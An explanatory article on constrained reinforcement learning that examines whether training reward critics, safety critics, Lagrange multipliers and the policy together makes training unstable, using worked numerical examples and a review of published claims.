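# Why training reward critics, safety critics and the policy together makes safe reinforcement learning unstable

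## Constrained reinforcement learning and the networks it trains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, also requires some measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, to stay within a limit. Researchers apply it mostly to robots and self-driving vehicles, usually in simulation. Many of its methods train three neural networks together: a policy that chooses actions, a reward critic that predicts future reward and a safety critic that predicts future harm. Each network learns from quantities that the others produce, and a number of papers attribute training runs that swing back and forth or break down to this arrangement. Whether they are right depends on what each network estimates and when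 the algorithm updates it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states (for a robot, its position and speed), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on earlier history. Each action also brings a reward r(s, a), a number that depends on the state s and the action a.

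A policy, written π, is the rule that chooses an action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and puts out an action, or a probability for each action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The performance of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

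Jʳ(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that can happen while π chooses the actions.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a cost limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the definition that much later work uses, and credit the framework to a 1999 book by Altman. Their version allows several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough here. The expected cumulative cost Jᶜ(π) has the same form as Jʳ(π), with costs in place of rewards, and the first standard problem is

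maximise Jʳ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ d.

An exercise in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. The first is better in ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward alone, but the constrained problem rules it out because its cost exceeds the limit.

If the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves this problem exactly, without training a network. Networks are used when the state is a camera image or a long list of sensor readings and the program has to discover the dynamics by acting.

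### A limit on the average, or a limit in every state

An expected-cost limit constrains only the average cost. Suppose a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. A policy that crashes in one run out of twenty has an expected cost of at most 0.05, so it satisfies the constraint. Designers care about the average for some quantities, such as energy use or network delay, but usually not for collisions. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a vehicle has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a good average distance doesn't prevent a crash in a single time step.

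The second standard problem therefore puts the constraint on each state. It uses a function h(s) that is zero or below when state s is acceptable and positive when it is not:

maximise Jʳ(π) subject to h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor has to keep its altitude z between 0.5 and 1.5, and h is the larger of 0.5 − z and z − 1.5. At an altitude of 1.2, h is −0.3 because the quadrotor is 0.3 below the ceiling. At 1.6, h is +0.1, which is a violation. h also provides a cost signal for the expected-cost problem, equal to 1 when h is positive and 0 otherwise.

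A program that meets the constraint now may be unable to keep meeting it. A feasible state is one from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 20 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. It left the feasible states five metres earlier. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also use emergency braking as their running example, and point out that papers in this field have defined feasibility inconsistently. Some mean that a cumulative cost stays below its limit, and others mean that no state ever violates the constraint. Here, feasibility always has the second meaning.

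In theory, the two problems are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cumulative cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. The equivalence is less useful in practice, because Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit of zero can lead to very poor reward. They also list other forms of the limit, including a cap on the average cost per step and a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold.

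Benchmarks often state the budget as the undiscounted cost of an episode (one complete run of the task), but the network that predicts cost, called the critic, works with discounted sums, so the two are in different units. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0.025 per step has an undiscounted cost of 25, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is only about 2.5. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) therefore converts the episode budget into the critic's units.

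### What the critics estimate

A critic is a network that predicts the long-run consequences of behaviour. The reward critic estimates Qʳ(s, a), the expected discounted reward if the program takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. The cost critic estimates Qᶜ(s, a), the same quantity for costs. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses a long-run value through the present step and the value one step later:

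Qʳ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Qʳ(s′, a′) ]

Qᶜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ Qᶜ(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy chooses there. The value of a state, Vʳ(s), is the average of Qʳ(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose in s. The advantage of an action, Aʳ(s, a) = Qʳ(s, a) − Vʳ(s), measures how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. The cost advantage Aᶜ(s, a) follows the same formula with costs in place of rewards, so a positive value means the action is worse than average.

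For the state-wise problem, adding up costs is the wrong operation, and a third quantity takes the place of the cost critic. The safety value function Vʰ(s) is the largest value of h anywhere on the path that the policy follows from s. If it is zero or below, the whole path is safe. Its Bellman equation, for a system in which each action has one definite outcome, contains a maximum instead of a sum:

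Vʰ(s) = max{ h(s), Vʰ(s′) }

The worst violation from now on is the larger of the present violation and the worst future one. A positive safety value means that the policy being evaluated will violate the constraint, though another policy might avoid doing so. A state is feasible when the lowest safety value that any policy can achieve from it is zero or below. The term "safety critic" covers both a cost critic and a learned safety value function.

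The equation with the maximum has a defect that matters for learning. Imagine a state with h = −1 that always leads back to itself. The correct safety value is −1, but a value of 5 satisfies the equation just as well, since the maximum of −1 and 5 is 5. A network that starts from a wrong estimate may never receive a correction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the usual remedy, a discounted version that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

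Vʰ(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Vʰ(s′) }

With γ = 0.9 the right-hand side turns the false value of 5 into 4.4, then into 3.86, and so on down towards −1, the only solution left. Such an update is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two candidate solutions closer together by at least a fixed factor. But the equation no longer describes the true worst violation exactly, so the usual practice is to move γ towards 1 during training.

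### Bootstrapping on a three-state chain

An algorithm trains a critic to match target values. It can compute these by waiting until the episode ends and adding up the rewards or costs received. It can also bootstrap, which means using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as the target, with the critic's own current estimate as the value of the next state.

For example, suppose a policy moves through states A, B and C in order, and then the episode ends. Only the step out of C brings a reward (10) and a cost (1). The values of h are −2 in A, −1 in B and +0.5 in C, and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at zero, and each sweep recomputes all three states from the previous sweep's estimates. The sweeps use the plain maximum for the safety value, which causes no trouble in a chain without loops.

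| Estimates for A, B, C | Reward value | Cost value | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| After sweep 2 | 0, 9, 10 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| After sweep 3 | 8.1, 9, 10 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Each sweep passes information about C back by one state. Until the third sweep, the safety estimate for A stays at zero, which counts as safe, even though the path from A ends in a violation.

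Errors propagate in the same way. If the reward critic overestimates C by 2 and puts it at 12, the target for B becomes 10.8 and the target for A 9.72, so the error shrinks to 1.8 and then to 1.62. The maximum in the safety critic's target does not shrink errors like this. If the safety critic puts C at −0.3 instead of +0.5, both B and A receive a target of −0.3, and the critic marks the entire chain as safe. Discounting shrinks this error but introduces another. With γ = 0.9, the exact discounted safety values are 0.5 for C, 0.35 for B and 0.115 for A. If one more state with h = −2 comes before A, its discounted value is about −0.10, so it is wrongly marked as safe three steps before the violation. With γ = 0.99, its value is about +0.44, and it is correctly marked as unsafe.

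Chen and colleagues name both weaknesses of the one-step target: it spreads information backward slowly, and it depends on estimates that are poor early in training. Waiting for the full episode avoids both. On the chain, this would give the right answers at once, but in a system with chance events the totals vary a great deal from run to run, and the program cannot learn until a run ends. Most algorithms therefore bootstrap, at least in part.

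### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

With critics in hand, the algorithm still has to weigh reward against cost. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but then somebody has to guess its size. Bista gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision: a policy may still accept the collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They combine the objective and the constraint of the expected-cost problem into one expression,

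L(π, λ) = Jʳ(π) − λ ( Jᶜ(π) − d ),

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that may not fall below zero. The policy should make L as large as possible and the multiplier should make it as small as possible. For a fixed multiplier the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the modified reward r − λc, the form that *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses for its policy update. For a fixed policy, the multiplier should rise when the cost is above the limit and fall when it is below:

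λ ← max{ 0, λ + η ( Jᶜ(π) − d ) }

The step size η controls how quickly the multiplier changes. With a limit of 25, a cost of 35 and η = 0.01, a multiplier of 1.0 rises to 1.1. If the cost then drops to 20, the multiplier falls to 1.05. Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, and the cost can oscillate around the limit.

The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, so changing it can change which action scores highest. In Bista's example, a drone that provides mobile coverage chooses between three actions. Moving to a crowded spot at high power has a reward advantage Aʳ of 5.2 and a cost advantage Aᶜ of 1.4. Hovering has advantages of 2.8 and 0.2, and flying to the charger has 0.7 and −0.5. Each action's score is Aʳ − λAᶜ. At Bista's multiplier of 4, the scores are −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, so the action with the largest reward advantage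 scores lowest. With these figures, moving to the crowded spot scores highest when the multiplier is below 2, hovering when it is between 2 and 3, and flying to the charger when it is above 3.

A single multiplier is enough when the constraint applies to one average. The state-wise problem has a separate constraint for every state, so Yu and colleagues replace the single multiplier with another network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. They cap its output because no policy can satisfy the constraint in an infeasible state, and the multiplier there would otherwise grow without bound.

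### One training cycle

An actor-critic algorithm is one that trains a policy (the actor) together with one or more critics. A typical constrained version repeats four steps.

The program first runs the current policy in the environment and records each state, action, reward, cost and next state. A method with a safety value function records h(s) instead of the cost.

Then the algorithm updates both critics. Suppose a recorded step brought a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The critics currently predict a future reward of 30 and a future cost of 4 for the next state and the action the policy would take there. With γ = 0.9, the new targets are 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 for reward and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for cost. The algorithm adjusts each critic's weights slightly to move its prediction towards its target, and does this for many recorded steps at once.

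In the third step, the algorithm holds the critics and the multiplier fixed and changes the policy's weights so that the policy favours actions with a high Qʳ(s, a) − λQᶜ(s, a). The limit d does not appear in this expression because it is the same for every action. Some algorithms use the advantages Aʳ − λAᶜ instead.

The algorithm updates the multiplier last, raising or lowering it according to the gap between the cost and its limit. Algorithms differ in where they get the cost figure. Yu, Ma and colleagues use the same safety critic to update the multiplier and the policy. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), the policy update uses discounted cost advantages from simulated experience, while the multiplier update uses the undiscounted cost of real episodes, so the two updates do not strictly share an objective. The cycle then repeats with the new multiplier,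 and the changed policy collects the next data.

Methods also differ in how often they run each step. Yu, Ma and colleagues run all four after every action. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of its method. One is built on PPO, a widely used algorithm that gathers a batch of fresh experience before each round of updates, and the other on SAC, which draws on a store of past experience.

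*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three settings by the data they train on. On-policy learning updates the policy with data that the current policy has just collected. Off-policy learning also stores experience from earlier versions of the policy, and trains on all of it while new data keep coming in. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction until training is over, and some offline methods train the critics only on actions that occur in the dataset.

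## What is meant by coupling and by instability

Coupling means that, in the training cycle just described, what each network learns depends on the current state of the others. Several papers claim that coupling makes training unstable.

### Who makes the claim, and what they cite

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) write in *COptiDICE* that actor-critic algorithms for constrained problems have to solve three intertwined optimization problems, for the critic, the actor and the Lagrange multiplier, "which can be very unstable in practice". Later papers cite this claim. Their method, for fixed datasets, replaces the three problems with a single minimization.

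Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, name a different set of three components: the reward values, the cost values and the policy. The multiplier is a further layer. They warn that "minor approximation errors can bootstrap across them and lead to severe instability", and therefore train their critics and policy in separate stages. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, separate the stages for the same reason. They say more mildly that joint training "can lead to instability", and cite only the two earlier papers as support.

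The claim also appears in work on online learning. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute the instability of primal-dual methods mainly to tight coupling between cost estimation and policy optimization. Their abstract, however, attributes it to the nonconvexity of the Lagrangian, whose value has many separate hills and dips as the action varies. These explanations are different, because a nonconvex Lagrangian would misdirect the policy even if the critics and the multiplier were held fixed.

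The cited papers support the claim less strongly than its wording suggests. For the three intertwined problems, Lee and colleagues cite two papers that propose such algorithms. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyzes one mathematically, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that its algorithm converges under certain assumptions. For the instability, both Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues cite *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). That paper documents severe failures, but in algorithms that maximize reward alone, with no cost critic and no multiplier.

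In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues also cite *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Saxena and Cao, 2020), a survey of a technique for generating images. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The two play a zero-sum game, in which one's gain is the other's loss, and the survey describes how they can oscillate without reaching an equilibrium. It supports a claim about safe reinforcement learning only by analogy.

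*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) shows that a generative adversarial network is a modified actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the actor can affect the reward, and the actor and critic usually have complementary objectives because a more accurate critic helps the policy. Pfau and Vinyals still see a danger, because a policy trained on a wrong value function may never visit the states that would correct it. The zero-sum comparison fits the policy and the multiplier much better, since the policy maximizes the Lagrangian and the multiplier minimizes it. The comparison therefore lends little support to the trio that Zheng and colleagues name, which leaves out the multiplier.

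### The dependencies, one arrow at a time

An algorithm with separate reward and cost critics can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from one component to another whenever the first changes what the second learns.

The reward critic and the cost critic both depend on the policy, because their targets use the action that the policy would choose next. Each critic also depends on its own estimates, because it bootstraps. The policy depends on both critics and on the multiplier λ, because it moves towards actions with a high Qʳ − λQᶜ.

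Which components directly affect the multiplier λ depends on where the algorithm gets its cost figure. Tessler and colleagues use the measured cost of sampled episodes, not a critic's estimate, so an error in the critic can affect the multiplier only by changing the policy. Their algorithm also has a single critic, trained on the penalized reward r − λc, so every change in λ directly changes what the critic has to predict.

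In online learning, the policy also affects the critics through the data it collects. Lin (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this effect justifies joint training online, because an improved policy collects new experience that can correct the critic. With a fixed dataset, this correction never happens, but all the other influences remain.

An error in one critic can reach the other only through the policy or the multiplier, and it takes a different form when it does. Suppose that in the next state a vehicle can go fast, with a reward value of 30 and a cost value of 4, or slow, with values of 24 and 1. With λ = 3, the scores (reward value minus λ times cost value) are 18 and 21, so the policy goes slow. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of going fast as 2.5, the score for fast rises to 22.5 and the policy switches. If the present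 step brings a reward of 2 and no cost, and γ is 0.9, the reward critic's target jumps from 23.6 to 29, which is the correct reward value for a policy that goes fast. The cost critic's target is now 2.25, when it should be 3.6. The cost critic's error has therefore carried over into its own target, while the reward critic has a new target that is accurate but that it has not yet learned.

### The argument, premise by premise

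Set out in full, the argument has three premises and two inferences:

1. The critics' targets depend on the policy.
2. The policy's gradient, the direction in which training changes its weights, depends on both critics.
3. The multiplier depends on the estimated cost.
4. Errors therefore circulate among the components.
5. So training is unstable.

The critics depend on the policy by definition if they estimate the value of the policy being trained. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. remove this dependence by having the critics estimate something else. In any actor-critic algorithm with two critics, the policy depends on both by construction. The multiplier always depends on some cost figure, but that figure need not come from a critic, as Tessler et al.'s algorithm shows.

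These dependencies let an error travel around the loop, but the error does not necessarily grow as it travels. Kumar and colleagues give a bound for a single critic that estimates the values of the best possible policy. In each round of updates, the total error is at most the new error made in that round plus γ times the worst expected error left over from the round before. If every round adds a new error of 1, the bound rises towards 100 when γ is 0.99 and towards 10 when γ is 0.9. An error of 100 may ruin the policy, but it is finite. The total error can grow without limit only if the new errors grow too. Kumar and colleagues expect new errors to be large for actions that the dataset lacks, because training never compares those estimates with an outcome. How large they get depends on the data and the network, so it has to be determined by experiment.

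The last inference, from circulating errors to unstable training, is empirical too. In Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, the critic and the policy depend on each other and on the multiplier, and the multiplier depends on the policy's cost. They nevertheless prove that the algorithm converges to a policy within the cost limit. The proof requires the critic to learn fastest and the multiplier slowest, and the policy to meet the constraint wherever training can no longer reduce the discounted cost. For the simpler version without a critic, they also assume that the estimates stay bounded, so the theorem for that version rules out endless oscillation but not divergence. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic …* (2023) studies how quickly related algorithms converge, again with a separate step size for each component. These theorems show that the dependencies alone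 don't entail instability, though they don't guarantee that a large neural network will train smoothly.

### Four different things called instability

Researchers use "instability" for outcomes that have different causes and need different evidence. The figures below are invented and assume a cost limit of 25 per episode.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Oscillation | Over one training run the episode cost goes 12, 41, 14, 39, 13 and never settles |
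| Divergence | The cost critic's prediction goes 20, 150, 3,000, 90,000 |
| Variation between random seeds | Five runs of the same algorithm end at costs of 8, 24, 25, 61 and 90 |
| Settling on an unsafe policy | The episode cost goes 70, 55, 48, 48, 48 |

Primal-dual methods are usually criticized for oscillating. *SGPC* (2026) describes severe swings in both reward and cost, especially when the policy is near the boundary of the safe set. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier shrinks, so reward dominates the update and the policy can become unsafe again.

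Divergence means that a quantity grows without limit. It is easy to recognize in a critic. If a step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no true discounted cost can exceed 100, so a prediction of 3,000 must be wrong. Kumar and colleagues found something close to this for reward when they trained SAC, the algorithm that draws on stored experience, on expert data from a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The critic predicted enormous positive returns while the policy's actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset didn't fix the problem.

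Some papers do not separate oscillation from divergence. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a vehicle controller with two Lagrangian methods, and reports both exploding policy gradients and violent oscillation in the critics' losses. It attributes this to the multiplier, which grows quickly after violations and directly scales the policy gradient. That mechanism is more specific than coupling in general. All the runs used one random seed, so it is unclear whether the results are typical. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two problems separately. It reports that its modified Lagrangian reduces oscillation by providing immediate feedback, and prevents the policy from diverging by giving the optimization problem a better shape.

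A random seed is the number that determines a run's initial weights and chance events. Results can vary between seeds even when each run's training curve is smooth, so detecting this variation requires repeating the training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did so with five seeds in four tasks that limit a robot's speed. Its proposed method reached high reward with almost no cost, while the methods it was compared with varied more, and only some of them met the cost limit of zero.

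Training that settles on an unsafe policy is, strictly speaking, stable, but authors often count it as instability. Zheng and colleagues tested BCQ-Lag, a method that adjusts a multiplier while learning from a fixed dataset. In a task that limits HalfCheetah's speed, it finished with slightly more reward than the best run in the data and about 57 times the permitted cost. They attribute its poor results to coupled training. But they report only final scores for BCQ-Lag, averaged over three seeds, and show learning curves only for their own method. The same score could come from training that was still oscillating, or from training that settled early on a policy that moved too fast because the penalty was too small.

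### Coupling and conflict

Reward and safety often conflict because the policy that earns the most reward breaks the safety limit, so every safe policy earns less. This conflict is part of the task, and would remain even if the designer knew every value exactly and computed the best policy by linear programming instead of training. Coupling comes from the algorithm and is present even in a task where the most rewarding route is also the safest.

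Tessler and colleagues' robot experiments give an idea of how large the effect of conflict can be. They trained HalfCheetah to run while keeping its average motor torque below 25%, using several fixed multipliers. With a multiplier of 0, it used 37.8% torque and earned a reward of about 2,990. With a multiplier of 0.1, it used 13.9% and its reward was slightly negative. Changes in the multiplier during training cannot explain the lost reward, because each multiplier was fixed. The more likely reason is that running takes torque. Their version with an adaptive multiplier ended in between, with a reward of about 1,547 and a torque of 26.7%, just over the limit.

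Zheng and colleagues list conflicting objectives and coupled learning as separate difficulties, but they blur the two when interpreting their results. They adapted the online method of Yu, Ma and colleagues to fixed datasets. In a driving simulator, the adapted version stayed well within the cost limit but earned almost no reward. In another set of tasks, its average cost was 17 times the limit. They attribute the failure to an intricate coupling of objectives, in which they include reward, safety and the mismatch between the policy and the data. The scores don't show how much each contributed. Training the critics separately from the policy would remove the coupling, but a designer would still have to decide how much reward to give up for safety.

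### Coupling without instability

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows the effect of coupling alone. A robot starts in state A. It can leave, which ends the episode with a reward of 5.2, or enter state B, which gives no reward or cost at that step. In B it can go fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slow, for a reward of 6 and no cost. Either action ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty λ is fixed at 5. In each round the algorithm computes both critics exactly for the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest Qʳ − λQᶜ in each state.

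| Round | Current policy in A and B | Reward and cost value of entering | Score for entering | Score for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter, fast | 9 and 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | Leave, slow | 5.4 and 0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | Enter, slow | 5.4 and 0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

All the dependencies between critics and policy are present in this example. The policy change in B alters what both critics predict for A, and these new predictions reverse the policy in A, but nothing changes after the third round. With a fixed penalty, Qʳ − λQᶜ is the exact value of the single reward r − λc, so the procedure is ordinary policy iteration, a standard algorithm that never makes a policy worse in any state. From A, the policy's score rises from 4.5 to 5.2 to 5.4. Because there are only four deterministic policies, the procedure must stop. Coupling alone is therefore not enough to cause oscillation or divergence.

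The algorithm can also converge to an unsafe policy. With a penalty of 3, going fast in B scores 7 and going slow scores 6, so the algorithm immediately settles on entering and going fast, at a discounted cost of 0.9. If the limit is 0.5, this policy permanently violates the constraint, even though the critics are exact and training never oscillates. Going slow scores higher only when the penalty is above 4, so the designer or a primal-dual method has to raise it past that value. The example leaves out estimation errors, gaps in the data and the time a neural network takes to adjust to a changed policy, and any explanation of why coupled training fails has to involve at least one of these.

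## Critics that evaluate a changing policy

In the robot example, the algorithm recomputed both critics exactly before each policy change. With a neural network critic, each update moves the estimates only part of the way towards their target, and by the next update the policy has changed and the target has moved. The critic's estimates therefore always lag behind the current policy.

### How far a critic falls behind

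Suppose each update closes 10% of the gap between the cost critic's estimate and the true expected cost, and the policy change between updates raises the true cost by 0.5. The gap widens at first, because 10% of a small gap is less than 0.5. It levels off at about 5 before each update, where the update closes 0.5 of the gap and the next policy change adds 0.5 back. The estimate is then about 4.5 too low after every update.

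The table shows how this affects a multiplier that starts at 1, with a cost limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01.

| Updates since the true cost reached 25 | True cost | Critic's estimate | Multiplier | Multiplier with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 27 | 22.5 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 25 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 17 | 33.5 | 29 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

When the true cost is 27, the policy is violating the constraint, but the critic's estimate is 22.5, so the algorithm lowers the multiplier. It does so for eight updates in a row, and the multiplier doesn't return to 1 until the true cost reaches 33.5. The table assumes that the cost rises at a constant rate. In a real algorithm, a falling multiplier would reduce the penalty on costly actions, which could make the cost rise faster.

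When the policy becomes safer, the same lag makes the cost estimate too high, so the multiplier keeps rising after the violation has ended. These delayed reactions can die out or grow into lasting oscillation, depending on how strongly the policy responds to the multiplier. An algorithm that measures cost from complete episodes, like Tessler and colleagues', would move the multiplier in the right direction, but its policy would still learn from an outdated critic.

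In general, if each update closes a share α of the gap and the true value changes by δ between updates, the error settles at δ(1 − α)/α. In the example, a critic that closes half the gap at each update would be only 0.5 too low. Slowing the policy down so that the cost rises by 0.05 per update would reduce the error to 0.45. Setting α to 1 would eliminate this error, but the targets come from random samples, so the critic would copy their noise.

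Bootstrapping causes a further delay, because one full sweep of Bellman updates guarantees only that the largest error shrinks to γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, as in the example, the guaranteed reduction is 10%. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in experiments, it is 1%, and in the worst case the same drift could leave an error of 49.5. On the three-state chain, however, all errors disappeared after three sweeps.

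Many algorithms also compute their targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called a target network. This keeps the targets steadier and makes training smoother, but it also lengthens the lag. In the quadrotor experiments by Yu and colleagues, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. By the formula above, it trails a steadily moving critic by 199 updates' worth of change.

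### A feasible set that changes during training

Lag matters even more when the safety critic is used to classify states as safe or unsafe. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022 for state-wise constraints, uses its safety critic this way. The current policy's feasible set is the set of states whose safety value Vʰ(s) is zero or below.

This set is usually smaller than the largest feasible set, which contains all feasible states. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a state 30 metres from the wall is feasible. A half-trained policy that brakes at half strength needs 50 metres and crashes from the same state. Once the policy learns to slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 29 metres, and the state joins the policy's feasible set. A lagging critic would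 still mark the state as unsafe for some time. If the policy later learned to brake less to arrive sooner, the critic would keep marking the state as safe after it had become dangerous.

Yang and colleagues show the same development in their emergency braking task. The policy violates the constraint after 50 training steps but keeps the vehicle's whole path within it after 10,000. They describe the feasible region of a typical safe reinforcement learning policy as starting small and gradually expanding. The safety critic therefore has to follow a boundary that moves for most of training.

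RCRL's objective treats feasible and infeasible starting states differently. If F is the largest feasible set, the problem is

maximise E[ Vʳ(s) if s is in F, and −Vʰ(s) otherwise ] subject to Vʰ(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in F.

From a feasible state, the policy should earn as much reward as it can without ever violating the constraint. If the state is infeasible, a violation is unavoidable, so the policy should ignore reward and keep the worst violation small. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover all of F, any policy that satisfies these constraints has F as its own feasible set, meaning it stays safe from every state where that is possible.

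### A separate multiplier for every state

The algorithm cannot solve this problem directly because it doesn't know F in advance. RCRL gets around this with a Lagrangian that covers all starting states, feasible or not:

L(π, λ) = E[ Vʳ(s) − λ(s) Vʰ(s) ]

The policy maximizes this expression and the multiplier function λ(s) minimizes it. If each state had its own independent multiplier, the update would be

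λ(s) ← max{ 0, λ(s) + η Vʰ(s) }.

In a feasible state, the multiplier rises until the policy becomes safe there, and then it can fall. In an infeasible state it never falls, because Vʰ(s) is positive under every policy. If the best achievable safety value is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the multiplier grows by at least 0.02 per update and reaches at least 100 after 5,000 updates. This growth is useful because it makes the reward count less in that state, until the policy is trained there only to reduce the violation, as the original objective requires. Yu and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution in the limit as the cap on the multiplier goes to infinity. With a finite cap, the solutions match only approximately.

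A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so the algorithm cannot store a separate multiplier for each. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multiplier network that RCRL uses instead. It limits the expected discounted cost from each starting state rather than the worst violation, so its "feasible" states are those from which some policy can keep the cost within that limit.

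Ma and colleagues also use the multiplier to classify states. In theory, it goes to zero where the constraint doesn't restrict the policy, to a positive finite value where the policy is right at the limit, and to infinity where no policy can comply. In practice, they need a cut-off for "infinite", which they set at 2 in their obstacle tasks. This classification is uncertain during training, because the multiplier also rises in feasible states where the current policy has not yet learned to be safe, or where the critic lags behind the policy and still predicts a violation.

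On a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, the final policies trained with a constraint on every starting state exceeded the limit on dangerous actions in 3 of 100 episodes. Two Lagrangian methods with a single multiplier, which constrains only the average over starting states, did so in 52 and 66 episodes, though they earned somewhat more reward. This is good evidence that constraining every starting state prevents more bad episodes than constraining the average. The comparison is only weak evidence about stability, because the methods also differed in their underlying learning algorithm.

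Ma and colleagues found that plain alternating updates converged poorly. They updated the policy and the multiplier network less often than the critics, and delayed training the multiplier network until the estimated cost was close to the limit. They report that this made training much more stable, but list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates as unsolved problems.

### Timescale separation

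The formula for the lag shows that slowing the policy relative to the critic reduces the critic's error. If the true value changes by 0.005 per update instead of 0.5, the error in the example falls from 4.5 to 0.045. Timescale separation takes this idea to its limit by making each component learn so much faster than the next that the slower one is effectively fixed while the faster one learns.

The technique is older than RCRL. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) puts the critic on the fastest timescale and the multiplier on the slowest. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), from which Yu and colleagues borrow much of their proof, explains why this ordering simplifies the analysis. When studying one variable, one can treat slower variables as constants and assume that faster ones have already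 converged to the values determined by its current value. Researchers still use the same order, for example in *Actor-Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025).

In RCRL, the step sizes at update k are β₁(k) for both critics, β₂(k) for the policy and β₃(k) for the multiplier network. The theorem imposes three conditions:

- The sum of each sequence over all updates is infinite.
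- The sum of the squares of each sequence is finite.
- The ratios β₂(k)/β₁(k) and β₃(k)/β₂(k) go to zero.

An infinite sum of step sizes lets a component travel any distance, so it cannot get stuck just because its steps become too small. A finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. The condition on the ratios separates the timescales. The policy's movement per update is proportional to β₂, and the share of the gap that the critic closes per update is proportional to β₁, so the lag is roughly proportional to β₂/β₁ and disappears as this ratio goes to zero.

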